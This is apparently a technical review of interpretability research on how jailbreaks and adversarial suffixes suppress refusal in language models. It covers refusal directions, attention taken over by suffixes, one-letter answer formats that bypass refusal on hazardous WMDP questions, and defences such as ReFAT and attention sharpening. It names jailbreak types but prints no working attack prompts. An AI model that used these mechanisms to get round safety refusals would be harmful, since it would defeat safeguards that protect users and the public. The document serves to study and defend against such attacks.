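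But these gains don't prove that the refusal direction is essential, because a model can evidently learn to resist suffixes in other ways. Two other kinds of adversarial training, which disturb the model's internal vectors without singling out the refusal direction, did slightly better than ReFAT against GCG on Llama 3 8B (11.8% and 9.1%). ReFAT did better than both against PAIR, and far better when researchers removed the refusal direction themselves, which is the change it was trained to withstand. It also needed about a tenth of the compute.

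In Yu and colleagues' examples of GCG prompts that still worked, the suffix had pushed the model into Italian or slang. They had computed the direction partly from harmless instructions in standard English, and think a more varied set would help. Recomputing the direction may matter less. *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2025) reports tests of a similar defence on Llama 3 8B, in which a single fixed direction balanced safety and general ability better than recomputed directions or a separate one for each layer.

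### How many directions refusal needs

The mean difference is one direction that controls refusal, but the original tests don't rule out others. Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025) searched for them in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*. They started from a random vector and adjusted it step by step until adding it caused refusals and removing it stopped them without changing answers to harmless requests. In models from the Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 families, the resulting vectors controlled refusal about as well as the mean difference or better, with fewer side effects. They lowered TruthfulQA scores roughly 40% less than the mean difference did.

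The same search can look for a whole region of directions. Take vectors b₁, …, bₙ of length 1, all at right angles to one another. The combinations

λ₁b₁ + λ₂b₂ + … + λₙbₙ, with every λ at least zero and not all of them zero

form a cone. Wollschläger and colleagues adjusted the vectors until directions sampled from anywhere in the cone controlled refusal. They found such cones with up to five dimensions in every model they tested. As the dimension grew, more of the sampled directions worked badly, and this happened sooner in small models.

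Two directions in a cone may not do different jobs, even if they are at right angles. Wollschläger and colleagues removed a refusal direction at right angles to the mean difference and saw the mean difference weaken in later layers. Removing the mean difference also weakened the other direction. Each layer computes its output from the whole hidden state, so an edit along one direction can change another in later layers. The team therefore introduced a stricter test, **representational independence**, which two directions pass if removing either one leaves the other's cosine with the hidden state unchanged in every layer.

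Several directions passed, though each new one controlled refusal less well than the last. In Gemma 2 2B, removing four or more of these directions together stopped refusals more often than removing the mean-difference direction, which suggests they aren't just copies of one mechanism.

An optimised vector might still lie in a part of the space that no real prompt reaches. Wollschläger and colleagues tested this with suffixes trained partly to suppress one of the independent directions. The suffixes suppressed it, and 36% of the attacks succeeded. So a prompt can act on a refusal direction other than the mean difference, at least when someone optimises it to do so. However, the search for directions used the same target answers throughout, and the team had produced the answers to harmful requests by removing the mean difference. This may have favoured directions with a similar effect, a weakness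 they partly acknowledge.

In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) computed a direction for each of 11 groups of prompts that covered different reasons for refusing, including crime, hate speech, incomplete questions and requests for things a model can't do. In Gemma 2 9B, most pairs of directions had cosines between 0.4 and 0.6. Yet whichever direction they added, refusals of harmful and harmless requests rose in nearly the same way, and mainly the style of the refusal differed. However, at the steering strengths they report in detail, the models refused almost everything, which would hide many differences between directions.

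The directions differed more clearly when they were removed. On a mixed set of prompts, removing a direction computed from a single group stopped fewer than a quarter of refusals in most cases. Removing one direction computed from all 11 groups stopped 87% of refusals in Qwen 7B, 70% in Llama 3 8B and 81% in Gemma 2 9B. This partly supports the original claim. Refusals differ internally, but they have enough in common that removing one well-chosen direction stops most of them in these models.

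This doesn't seem to be true of all models. *Fast Multi-dimensional Refusal Subspaces via RFM-AGOP* (Winninger, July 2026) reports results for Qwen 3, a family of models that reason at length before answering. The table gives the share of harmful requests that each model answered.

| Model | Unedited | Mean difference removed | Five directions removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 1.7B | 20% | 80% | 94% |
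| Qwen3 4B | 2% | 51% | 92% |
| Qwen3 8B | 0% | 7% | 73% |
| Qwen3 14B | 0% | 6% | 19% |

Other ways of finding a single direction reached at most 23% in the 8B model and 6% in the 14B model. Removing up to ten random directions had no effect on either model, so general damage to the models does not alone explain the gain from removing more refusal directions.

Size alone doesn't make a model spread refusal over more directions, since Arditi and colleagues succeeded with one direction in the much larger Qwen 72B. Winninger also chose the layers where a classifier best separated harmful from harmless requests, and results from the Llama 3 family show that such layers can be poor places to control refusal. In the 14B model, even five directions achieved little and the edits lowered general ability, so the method may have missed what controls refusal there. Winninger names the difficulty of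 judging answers as the study's main problem.

The number of refusal directions probably also depends on the examples a model is trained on. According to *Refusal geometry reflects refusal training* (2026), training on refusals with varied openings can spread refusal over more directions and make removing one less effective. *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?* (2026) adds that refusal may be harder to remove from a newer model even if it has no more refusal directions, because later layers can compensate for the edit.

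For measuring attacks, a fall in the projection onto the mean difference is therefore more informative than the absence of a fall, because a prompt could weaken refusal along another direction without changing that projection.

### Stopping a refusal is easier than building one

*Broken Symmetry in LLM Refusal* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, August 2026) tested whether adding the refusal direction undoes the effect of removing it, as it should if refusal works like a switch. The researchers needed pairs of runs that were identical except for the refusal, so they used harmless questions with two options, A and B. One prompt told Qwen 2.5 7B to answer, and the other told it to withhold the answer and refuse.

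They first pasted hidden states from one run into the other. Pasting the answering run's state at the final token into the refusing run made the model give the correct answer every time. Pasting the refusing run's final-token state into the answering run left half of the answers in place and produced no refusals. The answers disappeared only when they pasted in the states at the last three tokens, and 84% of the outputs then became explicit refusals. When the second prompt instead told the model to give the wrong letter, the state at a single token was enough in both directions, so the asymmetry was not a general feature of instructions that override an answer.

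Liu and colleagues then averaged the difference between the two runs over 256 pairs. This mean difference accounted for 84 to 89% of the squared length of the individual differences, depending on the layer, so it seemed a good candidate for controlling whether the model refused. Adding half of it at layer 16 completely stopped the model from answering, but explicit refusals reached 84% only when they added twice the full difference. With amounts between these two, the model often neither answered nor refused properly. In a 26-billion-parameter Gemma 4 model, removing the mean difference could restore correct answers, but adding it never produced a proper refusal. In Qwen 2.5 14B and 32B, neither adding nor removing it had much effect, although it accounted for just as much of the individual differences.

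These refusals came from an instruction in the prompt rather than from safety training, and the direction separates two runs of the same question rather than harmful requests from harmless ones. The results therefore don't contradict Arditi and colleagues, who produced coherent refusals by adding their direction at every token. They agree with Kazei's finding that in Qwen3 1.7B, added directions changed how answers began much more often than they produced real refusals. Liu and colleagues found a similar asymmetry in a smaller test on harmful prompts. If the asymmetry holds generally, an attacker has an easier task than a defender who edits hidden states, because the attacker only has to disrupt a refusal, while the defender has to produce one.

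### Forcing a one-letter answer

The studies of suffixes leave open whether only attacks suppress the refusal direction. In *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal*, Epifantsev, Antipova and colleagues (November 2026) presented evidence that an ordinary formatting instruction can suppress it too. They used WMDP, a benchmark of 3,668 multiple-choice questions about hazardous biology, chemistry and cybersecurity, and made an open-ended version of each question by removing the options. They asked Llama 3.1 8B each open-ended question ten times. The model refused many of the questions at least once, and some of them most of the time. When they gave it the multiple-choice versions and told it to reply with only a letter, it almost never refused. It also picked the right letter about as often for the questions it usually refused in open-ended form as for those it never refused.

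The refusal direction, which they computed from a separate set of prompts that the model did or didn't refuse, showed the same contrast at layer 11:

| Prompts to Llama 3.1 8B | Cosine with the refusal direction |
|---|---|
| Harmful reference prompts | about 0.34 |
| WMDP questions it usually refuses, open-ended | 0.11–0.12 |
| The same questions, one-letter answer | 0.035–0.038 |
| Harmless prompts | about 0.03 |

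Epifantsev and colleagues also tested parts of the multiple-choice prompt separately. The instruction to give only a letter lowered the probability that the answer would open like a refusal from about 50% to about 5%, whether it came in the system prompt or in the user's message. With a sentence that only described the task as multiple choice, the probability was between 34% and 52%. This experiment did not measure the cosine, so the listed options could also have contributed to the fall in the cosine.

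The correct letter became the likely answer between layers 15 and 18, whereas in the open-ended format the tendency to refuse built up slowly from layer 11 onwards. To test whether choosing a letter gets in the way of refusing, the researchers disabled the ten attention heads that contributed most to the letters. The probability of a refusal opening rose from under 1% to about 5%, while disabling other heads from the same layers had almost no effect. The increase is small, so these heads can explain only part of the suppression. In Qwen3 8B, disabling the heads did not bring back the refusal opening, and the difference in cosine between the formats was weak and noisy.

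Nobody optimised the letter instruction as an attack, yet it lowered the hidden state's cosine with the refusal direction nearly to the level of harmless prompts. The low cosine matched the model's behaviour, since the model did answer the hazardous questions. But a low cosine doesn't show that a prompt is adversarial, or that the model has misclassified a dangerous question as safe. A fixed threshold would also work poorly, because the open-ended questions that Llama usually refused had only a third of the cosine of the harmful reference prompts.

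An instruction to reply with one letter dictates how the answer begins, and GCG searches for suffixes that make the model begin by agreeing. Both may lower the projection onto the refusal direction partly because the model is now set to begin with something other than "I cannot". A random suffix doesn't control for this, but a command to begin with a greeting, like the one Ben-Tov and colleagues used, would. If that command lowered the projection as much as a strong suffix but the model still withheld the harmful content, the lower projection could not by itself explain why the suffix works.

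## Attention moves from the request to the suffix

The last prompt token starts with the same vector in every conversation, so a suffix can change that token's hidden state only through attention. MLP layers may enlarge the change afterwards but can't start it.

### The heads that write refusal

Arditi and colleagues also examined why the adversarial suffix weakened the heads that normally add most to the refusal direction. They picked the eight heads in Qwen 1.8B whose outputs had the largest projection onto that direction on plain harmful requests, and checked which tokens those heads attended to. The heads normally attended mainly to the request, but when the adversarial suffix was added, much of their attention moved to it. Random suffixes did not have these effects, so the weakening isn't just a result of choosing the heads that scored highest on the plain requests.

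A head's output is a weighted sum of vectors from the tokens it attends to, so a suffix can lower the output's projection onto the refusal direction by taking weight from the request, and also by adding a vector with a negative projection. Suppose a head gives the request a weight of 0.8 and the template tokens 0.2, and the request's vector has a projection of 5 onto the refusal direction while the template's has 0. The head then contributes 0.8 × 5 = 4. If a suffix takes 0.6 of the weight from the request, the contribution drops to 0.2 × 5 = 1 when the suffix's vector has a projection of 0. If that vector has a projection of −2, the suffix also subtracts 0.6 × 2 = 1.2, and the total becomes −0.2. Arditi and colleagues show that attention and output change together, which is consistent with either case.

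Other attacks may affect other heads. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just A Few Attention Heads* (2025) scores each head in Llama 2 by its influence on safety, then adds up the eight highest scores for each prompt. The total was much lower for several kinds of jailbreak than for the original requests, and different attacks weakened different heads.

### Blocking and restoring the path

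Tokens can't attend to later tokens, so a suffix can't change the hidden states of a request that comes before it. It can still affect the answer, because the template tokens attend to the suffix before the answer starts, and the answer's tokens can attend to it directly as the model generates them.

Ben-Tov, Geva and Sharif tested which route matters, using far more data than the single suffix studied in 2024. They combined 1,200 GCG suffixes with 741 requests into nearly 900,000 prompts and ran them on Gemma 2 2B, a small chat model from Google. When they used attention knockout to block the path from the suffix to the template tokens, previously successful attacks failed, even though the answer's tokens could still attend to the suffix. The attack therefore depends on how the suffix changes a few template tokens before the model begins its answer.

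However, knockout also changes the paths it doesn't block. Attention weights add up to 1, so blocking attention to the suffix raises the weights on everything else. If a template token's attention weights were 0.6 on the suffix, 0.1 on the request and 0.3 on other template tokens, the last two would rise to 0.25 and 0.75. The model might start refusing again because the suffix's contribution has gone, or because the request's contribution has more than doubled.

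Ben-Tov and colleagues also ran a patching experiment, which adds the suffix's contribution instead of removing it. In each of 300 matched pairs of failed and successful attacks, they copied what the suffix passes to the template tokens from the successful run into the failed one. This usually made the failed attack work.

The model can still give a relevant answer when the template tokens take little from the request, because the answer's tokens can attend to the request directly. The suffix tokens come after the request, so they can also attend to it and may pass on some of its content. The attack can therefore succeed without hiding the topic from the model, as long as it changes how the answer begins.

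### Measuring the suffix's share

To find out how far the suffix takes over, Ben-Tov and colleagues split the attention output at a template token into the contributions of different groups of tokens. A token's contribution is its attention weight times the vector that the head computes from its hidden state, added up over all heads in the layer. Let c(G) be the summed contribution of a group of tokens G, and y the layer's whole attention output at that position. The dominance score of the group is

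dominance(G) = (c(G) · y) / ‖y‖²

The score measures how much of y the group supplies, counting only the part of its contribution that lies along y. Take vectors with two entries:

| Group | Contribution | Dot product with (4, 0) | Dominance score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suffix | (3, 1) | 12 | 12/16 = 0.75 |
| Request | (0.4, −0.6) | 1.6 | 1.6/16 = 0.10 |
| Chat template | (0.6, −0.4) | 2.4 | 2.4/16 = 0.15 |
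| Whole output | (4, 0) | 16 | 1.00 |

The scores always add up to 1, but a single score can be negative or greater than 1. If one group contributed (5, 0) and another (−1, 0), their scores would be 1.25 and −0.25.

Dominance can differ a lot from attention weight because the vector a head takes from a heavily weighted token may be short. For example, a token with a weight of 0.9 and a vector of length 1 adds less than a token with a weight of 0.1 and a vector of length 20.

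Ben-Tov and colleagues compared the dominance scores of six kinds of suffix, including GCG strings, the historical fact, the instruction to answer in capitals and the command to begin with a greeting. The GCG strings accounted for an unusually large share of the template tokens' attention output. Ordinary text in the same position, even a forceful instruction, accounted for a smaller share. The comparison does not show whether the greeting command also lowers the projection onto the refusal direction.

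GCG suffixes also differed in dominance, and those with higher dominance tended to work on more requests. At layer 20 of the model's 26, the correlation was 0.55. With 1,200 suffixes, a correlation that large is very unlikely to arise by chance, even if layer 20 was picked because its correlation was the highest. Still, dominance leaves most of the variation in how many requests a suffix worked on unexplained.

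The correlation remained when the researchers looked only at failed attacks. This suggests that dominance isn't just a by-product of the model being about to comply, because the correlation would then disappear among the failures. A widely effective suffix tends to take a large share even on requests where it doesn't work, so a high score on a single prompt is weak evidence that the attack on that prompt succeeded.

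The score has two limitations that more data would not remove. First, it counts everything that arrives through the suffix's tokens as the suffix's contribution, though some of that may be information about the request that those tokens picked up in earlier layers. Second, it measures the size of a contribution but not its direction. With the values in the table, the suffix would add 3 to refusal if the refusal direction were (1, 0) and subtract 3 if it were (−1, 0). Its dominance would be 0.75 in both cases.

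### What the added text contributes

Two later studies connect the amount of attention with the refusal direction. *LLM Jailbreaks Exploit Attention Sinks* examines attention sinks, which are tokens that receive far more attention from later tokens than their content seems to justify. Examples include the marker at the start of the text, punctuation marks and chat template tokens. The study found that tokens in adversarial suffixes are prone to become sinks too, and that the changes they cause lie along the refusal direction, so that the hidden state points less and less towards refusal from layer to layer. The finding held for several models and several methods of making suffixes.

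*Robust Harmful Features Under Jailbreak Attacks* (Yin, Han and Li, 2026) examined individual attention heads in Llama 2 7B and Llama 3 8B. Besides suffixes, it covered PAIR, AutoDAN and many-shot jailbreaking, which fills the prompt with invented dialogues in which an assistant answers harmful questions. It kept only cases in which the model refused the plain request but answered the version with the attack. Of about 10,000 attacks, 378 on Llama 2 and 176 on Llama 3 met this condition.

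Arditi and colleagues measured only what a head adds directly to the refusal direction. A head in an early layer can also contribute indirectly, if later heads turn its output into refusal. To include such heads, Yin and colleagues traced the refusal direction back from a middle layer (12 in Llama 3, 14 in Llama 2) through the weights of the attention heads below. This gave each head its own direction, and they scored the head by the dot product of its output with that direction. They then compared the scores for harmless requests, refused harmful requests and successful attacks.

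They first selected heads whose scores for harmful and harmless requests overlapped by less than half, and sorted these by what happened under attack.

| Heads that distinguish harmful from harmless requests | Llama 3 8B | Llama 2 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Little change under attack | 80 | 43 |
| Lower scores under attack | 21 | 20 |
| Higher scores under attack | 17 | 19 |

More than 60% of the heads with lower scores were in the first four layers, and most of those with higher scores were in layers 5 to 12. So the attacks did not weaken every head that responds to harm. In Llama 3, about two thirds of these heads changed little, and others responded more strongly than before.

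Yin and colleagues then divided each head's score among the tokens of the prompt. A token's part is its attention weight times the projection of its vector onto the head's direction, rescaled by the head's average and spread on harmless requests. The tokens of the original request contributed about the same in both groups of heads, with medians within 0.15 standard deviations of zero. The difference between the groups came from the text added by the attack, whose median contribution was about −1.5 standard deviations in the heads with lower scores and about +1.5 in those with higher scores.

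Part of this result follows from how they sorted the heads. Heads chosen because their scores fall under attack must have negative contributions from somewhere, but those didn't have to come from the added text. If the attacks had worked only by drawing attention away from the request, the added text would have contributed close to zero. In the terms of the earlier example, the added text seems to take up weight and also have a vector with a negative projection.

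The heads with lower scores also appear to matter for refusal. When Yin and colleagues suppressed a few of them on plain harmful requests, both models answered most of the requests they had refused. Suppressing randomly chosen heads led to compliance in only 4% of cases in Llama 3 and 10% in Llama 2. Weakening the lower-scoring heads is therefore enough to stop refusals, but real attacks may also work in other ways, as Yin and colleagues acknowledge. They didn't restore the heads during a real attack to see whether the models would refuse again.

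The study traces the direction back through the attention heads but leaves out the MLP layers, which may change the signal on the way. The sample includes only successful attacks, so we don't know whether failed ones weaken the same heads. Because so few attacks on Llama 3 worked, the 176 pairs may come from unusually effective prompts or unusually mild requests.

### Attacks that put text before the request

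GCG suffixes come after the request, where the template tokens can attend to them easily. Many other attacks surround the request with text or put everything in front of it. Hu, Chen and Ho (2025), in *Attention Slipping*, tested whether the request loses attention in these cases as well. They added up the attention weights that the last prompt token gives to the request, and divided the total with the attack by the total without it:

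attention rate = weight on the request with the attack / weight on the request alone

Any extra text tends to lower this rate, since the weights must add up to 1. For GCG, Hu and colleagues therefore compared the suffix at the start of the search with the suffix at the end. In Gemma 2 9B, the median rate over all heads and layers fell from about 0.8 to about 0.3. Both suffixes were 60 tokens long, so the search itself must have caused this further fall. The rate also dropped in the other three models, which had 7 or 8 billion parameters.

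AutoDAN and many-shot prompts offer no such sequence from failure to success, so Hu and colleagues made one by replacing all, half, a quarter, an eighth or none of the attack text with the letter "x". As they left more of the text intact, the attacks succeeded more often and the request received less attention. This is weaker evidence than the GCG comparison because rows of "x" contain almost no information. Any meaningful text might draw more attention than they do, even if it has no effect on refusal. A harmless passage of the same length would have been a better control.

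*Beyond Suffixes* (Eddoubi, Abdullahi and Hassan, 2026) reports a clearer exception. The study placed GCG strings either before or after the request and measured how much attention the opening tokens of the harmful answer gave to the string and to the request. When the string came last, it received more attention in the later layers, as in earlier studies. When it came first, the request kept most of the attention in most layers, even though the attack succeeded. The string received more attention in the early layers, but this didn't fully account for the success in every model. The paper concludes that attention must be interpreted alongside other internal measures, such as the refusal direction.

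A likely reason is that a string placed before the request can act through it. The request's tokens can attend to the string, so their hidden states may already have changed by the time the template tokens attend to them. An attention head could then give the request its usual weight and still receive a different vector from it. If so, the change at the last prompt token must arrive through attention whether the string comes before or after the request, but the adversarial text contributes a large share directly only when it is a suffix. Measuring dominance scores for GCG strings placed before the request would help test this.

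### Defences that act on attention

If the attack depends on a few very large contributions from the suffix, shrinking them should stop it. Ben-Tov and colleagues tested this by shrinking the strongest 1% of the contributions that reach the template tokens while the model processes a prompt. Attack success fell from about 60% to between 9% and 24%, and the model became slightly less useful on ordinary tasks. In a similar test, *LLM Jailbreaks Exploit Attention Sinks* reduced the influence of the sinks in the suffix, which lowered attack success by up to 84%.

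These results support the causal account, because damping a mere side effect would not weaken the attack much. They also show that much of the attack's effect passes through a small part of the model's computation. But some attacks still succeed after the damping, and Ben-Tov and colleagues tested only GCG and small models. Damping might weaken an attack much less if the attack spreads its influence over many moderate contributions or acts through the hidden states of the request.

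Hu and colleagues tried a less selective defence called attention sharpening. An attention head computes a raw score for each token and turns the scores into weights with an exponential function. Dividing the raw scores by a number T below 1 increases the differences between them. Two tokens with raw scores of 2 and 1 would normally get weights of 0.73 and 0.27, but with T = 0.5 they get 0.88 and 0.12. Hu and colleagues applied this to the prompt's tokens and chose T separately for each model. They tested it on GCG, AutoDAN, PAIR and many-shot jailbreaking attacks that had all succeeded without the defence. The win rate is the share of 805 ordinary tasks on which GPT-4 preferred the model's answer to that of an older reference model.

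| Model | Attack success with sharpening | Win rate without | Win rate with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 75% | 79.5% | 78.1% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 53% | 79.1% | 76.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 47% | 86.8% | 84.4% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 28% | 87.1% | 84.4% |
| Average | 51% | 83.2% | 80.7% |

Damping removed at least 60% of the successful attacks and sharpening removed about half, but damping may not be stronger, because the two studies used different models and attacks. Sharpening was tested on readable jailbreaks as well as suffixes.

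Its success is also weaker evidence about the mechanism. Hu and colleagues point out that sharpening could concentrate attention on the request, in which case the model may recognise the harm and refuse, or on the attack text, in which case it may lose track of the request and write something useless. Both would count as a failed attack, but only the first would mean that the defence had restored attention to the request. Counting refusals separately from irrelevant answers would show how often each happens.

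An attacker who knows about a defence can also search for prompts that get round it. Hu and colleagues ran GCG again with sharpening switched on during the search. Averaged over the four models, 42% of the attacks succeeded without the defence, 34% with T = 0.4 and 23% with T = 0.2. The defence helped most in the models that were easiest to attack. With T = 0.2, success fell from 63% to 11% in Qwen 2.5 7B, but only from 11% to 9% in Llama 3.1 8B.

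## Jailbreaks in ordinary language, and whether the model still registers harm

A readable jailbreak usually changes far more of the prompt than an adversarial suffix does. A role-play prompt can wrap a one-line question in several paragraphs of story and rules, all of which affect the hidden state at the end of the prompt, whether or not they help the attack. Researchers therefore look for what different jailbreaks have in common. One hypothesis is that jailbreaks make the request look harmless to the model, and another is that the model still registers the harm but no longer refuses.

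The main study of these jailbreaks, by Ball and colleagues, has two versions. The first, from June 2024, covers 25 jailbreak types and four models. The second, published in March 2026, adds one more type, three Llama models and several controls.

### What the jailbreak vectors share

Each type of jailbreak forms its own cluster in a PCA plot, but the jailbreak vectors, which are the averages of these clusters, resemble one another. In the 2024 version of their paper, Ball and colleagues found that most cosine similarities between the vectors were between 0.4 and 0.6. In the 2026 version, they report that the vectors for all the effective types have positive cosine similarities with one another, averaging 0.49 to 0.66 depending on the model.

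These findings are compatible. Suppose role play shifts the hidden state by (1, 1, 0) and a formatting trick shifts it by (1, 0, 1). The cosine similarity between the two shifts is 0.5 because both have the same first entry. PCA captures variation around the average, so an entry that never varies has no effect on the plot. The plot therefore shows two clusters, even though the shared entry makes up half of each vector's squared length.

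The part the jailbreak vectors share might be unrelated to the attacks' success, since most of these jailbreaks lengthen the prompt and add instructions. Ball and colleagues therefore built two control vectors, one from translating the requests into Italian, which rarely worked as a jailbreak, and one from 203 pairs of happy and sad statements. Both had clearly lower cosine similarity to the jailbreak vectors than those vectors had to each other, although the gap was smaller in MPT 7B.

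However, neither control adds instructions to a request. The collection already includes better candidates, which are near-copies of successful jailbreaks but rarely work themselves. One jailbreak, which forbids the model to apologise or use words such as "cannot", succeeded on 84% of requests with Vicuna 13B. A reversed version of about the same length, which invites the model to do both, succeeded on 5%. The published comparison has no vector for the reversed version. If that vector were just as similar to the other jailbreak vectors, the shared part would probably reflect the added instructions more than the success of the attack.

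### Subtracting one jailbreak's vector from another

Similar vectors can have different effects, so Ball and colleagues also tested whether the vector from one type of jailbreak could stop other types. For each type, they took 20 successful prompts that they had not used to build its vector. They scaled all the vectors to the same length and subtracted them, one at a time, from the model's activations at every token in a middle layer.

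After a jailbreak vector was subtracted, at most 14% of the attacks on the original four models still worked on average, compared with 57 to 71% after subtracting a random vector. Subtracting the GCG vector, which comes from meaningless strings, stopped all 760 attacks on the two Vicuna models and Qwen 14B, even though most of those attacks were written in ordinary language. In the three Llama models, 0 to 18% of attacks still worked after subtracting a jailbreak vector and 57 to 85% after subtracting a random one, but these percentages are based on only 37 to 50 prompts per model.

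The effect of the jailbreak vectors depended heavily on the layer. At layer 4 of Qwen 14B, the jailbreak vectors left 63 to 74% of attacks working, compared with 77% for the random vector. At layer 15, the jailbreak vectors left only 0.4 to 23% working.

The random-vector control rules out the possibility that any disturbance of this size would have had the same effect, but it is much weaker evidence that the jailbreaks share a mechanism. In a space with thousands of dimensions, a random vector is almost at right angles to any direction that controls refusal. The jailbreak vectors mostly point away from such a direction, so subtracting one of them pushes the model towards refusal. That push could stop a GCG attack even if GCG and role play worked in different ways.

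A stricter control would be a random vector with the same cosine to the refusal direction as a jailbreak vector. Another would be to subtract the jailbreak vectors while the model reads harmless requests and count the refusals. The closest available check is accuracy on MMLU, a general knowledge test. Subtracting jailbreak vectors lowered it by up to 2.8 percentage points in the Vicuna and MPT models and up to 5 in the Llama models, but by 16 in Qwen 14B. Qwen was also the model where almost every vector stopped every attack, so some of that success may come from steering too strongly.

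Ball and colleagues also ran the test in reverse by adding the vectors to plain harmful requests. The models then complied far more often than they did with a random vector. Something in the vectors is therefore enough to produce compliance, but it could simply be a component that weakens refusal.

### Does the request look less harmful?

To test whether jailbreaks hide harm from the model, Ball and colleagues computed a harmfulness direction. They paired each harmful request with a harmless version written by ChatGPT, took the difference between the two prompts' hidden states at the marker that ends the instruction, and averaged these differences across pairs. They measured the cosine similarity between this direction and the hidden states of successful jailbreaks.

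For plain harmful requests, the cosine rose steeply towards the end of the instruction. In most models it was lower at that point for jailbreaks, with the largest drop in Vicuna 13B and a much smaller one in MPT. But a larger drop did not mean a more successful jailbreak. On Qwen 14B, a prompt that casts the model as an "evil trusted confidant" succeeded on about 96% of requests but lowered the cosine only a little. The two types with the largest drops overall, "distractors" and "poems", succeeded on 79% and 33% of requests on Vicuna 13B, while a role play involving Machiavelli succeeded on 97%.

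Both types also place the harmful question among harmless tasks. Most of the text is harmless, and the last task before the marker, such as a cookie recipe or a haiku about Kant, is unrelated to the harmful question. The cosine could therefore fall a long way even if the model had fully registered that question a few lines earlier.

The 2026 version adds a more direct test. Ball and colleagues removed the part of each jailbreak vector along the harmfulness direction, then repeated the subtraction. The table shows how many previously successful attacks still worked.

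| Model | Full jailbreak vector | Without the harmfulness part | Random vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna 13B | 2% | 48% | 66% |
| Vicuna 7B | 2% | 40% | 57% |
| Qwen 14B | 0.1% | 30% | 61% |
| MPT 7B | 5% | 7% | 71% |
| Llama 2 13B | 0% | 58% | 80% |
| Llama 3 8B | 3% | 19% | 85% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 14% | 35% | 57% |

(For Llama 3 8B, the paper's summary gives 35% in the middle column, the same figure as for the 3B model. This looks like a copying error, because the detailed results average 19%.)

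The vectors lost about 70% of their advantage over a random vector in the Vicuna models and Llama 2, about half in Qwen and Llama 3.2 3B, a fifth in Llama 3 8B, and almost nothing in MPT. The loss also varied by jailbreak type within a model. On Qwen, the share of attacks that worked rose from 0.4% to 85% with the vector for a jailbreak that asks for a Wikipedia article, but was still only 6% with the GCG vector.

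The harmfulness direction accounts for much of the effect in most of these models, but other components can also stop attacks. Removing the direction only slightly lowered the cosine similarities between jailbreak vectors, which suggests that the vectors share more than a reduction in harmfulness. The result for MPT may partly reflect a poor direction. To check that their directions were meaningful, Ball and colleagues added them to harmless questions. Vicuna 13B then refused to say where to find gardening communities online, but MPT, in its published example, still listed peaceful ways to campaign for social change.

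That check reveals a larger problem, which is that the vector may represent refusal rather than harm. Arditi and colleagues computed their refusal direction in almost the same way and at similar tokens, and they noted that making a model refuse doesn't show which of the two a vector represents. Ball and colleagues recognised this and computed a second version of their vector, averaged over all the tokens of the instruction. With this version, the drops were smaller in most models but showed a similar pattern. However, they still measured the jailbreaks at the marker after the instruction, so a drop could mean that the request looked less harmful or only that the model was less likely to refuse it.

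### Harm at one token, refusal at another

*LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) proposes reading the harmfulness and refusal signals at different tokens. The work began with the observation that models refuse far fewer harmful requests when the chat template tokens after the request are missing. This suggested that refusal often forms at those tokens, after the model has processed the request.

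Zhao and colleagues compared hidden states at the last token of the user's instruction with those at the last token of the whole prompt in Llama 2, Llama 3 and Qwen2. To test whether each state represented harm or refusal, they used harmful requests that the models had accepted and harmless requests that the models had refused, none of which contained a jailbreak. Requests that the models handled correctly can't separate the two signals, because all the harmful ones were refused and all the harmless ones were accepted.

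At the last token of the instruction, the representations of harmful requests that the model accepted were closer to those of other harmful requests, and refused harmless requests were closer to other harmless ones. At the last token of the whole prompt, the representations grouped by whether the model refused. The forum summary of *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* also covers neighbouring tokens, but only the last token of the instruction separated both kinds of mistake by harmfulness in every model.

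This gives each prompt two scores of the form

score = similarity to refused harmful requests − similarity to accepted harmless requests

The harmfulness score uses the last token of the instruction, and the refusal score uses the last token of the whole prompt. For jailbreaks, the refusal score was generally negative, but the harmfulness score remained high for some categories. Those jailbreaks seem to stop the refusal without making the request look harmless to the model.

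Grouping alone can't show that the harmfulness and refusal signals have different effects. Refusals couldn't show this either, because adding either direction to harmless requests made the models refuse. Zhao and colleagues therefore added a question to each request: "Could this user prompt cause harm?" The model had to answer "Certainly" if the prompt could cause harm and "No" otherwise. For a request about baking a cake, adding the harmfulness direction changed the answer from the normal "No" to "Certainly", while adding the refusal direction generally left it at "No".

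The second result is ambiguous because "No" is also a natural way to start a refusal, so the refusal direction might have changed the model's assessment of the cake request without changing its answer. A harmful request gives a clearer test. The model normally answers "Certainly", and according to the conference slides by Zhao and colleagues, adding the refusal direction changed the answer to "No". A vector that made requests seem more harmful should have kept the answer at "Certainly". The two directions therefore do different things, although the test doesn't establish that the refusal direction leaves the assessment of harm unchanged. In a comment on *LLMs encode harmfulness and refusal separately*, an author added that the results are mixed without the forced choice of words, and that the model sometimes ignores the question and declines to answer.

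Zhao and colleagues also trained models to accept harmful instructions, and the harmfulness signal barely changed. They propose using this signal as a detector, called Latent Guard. On Qwen2, Latent Guard caught 75% of jailbreaks that use persuasion, compared with 17.8% for the separate classifier Llama Guard 3. So most of these prompts still looked harmful at the last token of the instruction.

### How separate the two directions are

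The cosine between the harmfulness and refusal directions is about 0.1 in Llama 2 and varies with depth in other models. *HARC* (Chua, Wu and colleagues, 2026) measured it in every layer of Llama 3.1 8B, where it peaked around layer 12 and then fell to its lowest values between layers 20 and 28. In Qwen 2.5 7B it stayed between 0.05 and 0.17 through most of the network, then rose sharply at the last layer. *Decided Upstream, Written Late* (2026), a study of a multilingual model, compared the harmfulness direction with the change that accompanies refusal and found cosines of at most 0.10 in every layer. Harmful and harmless requests were furthest apart at layer 9, while the change that accompanies refusal kept growing and was largest in the late layers.

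A low cosine between two directions is less surprising when they come from different tokens. Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows*, examined the template tokens just before the answer in four models. The hidden states there varied in only about 9 to 15 effective directions, compared with more than 33 at tokens in the text itself. Much of what distinguishes requests is therefore missing at the template tokens, so a direction computed there will tend to have a low cosine with one computed from the request.

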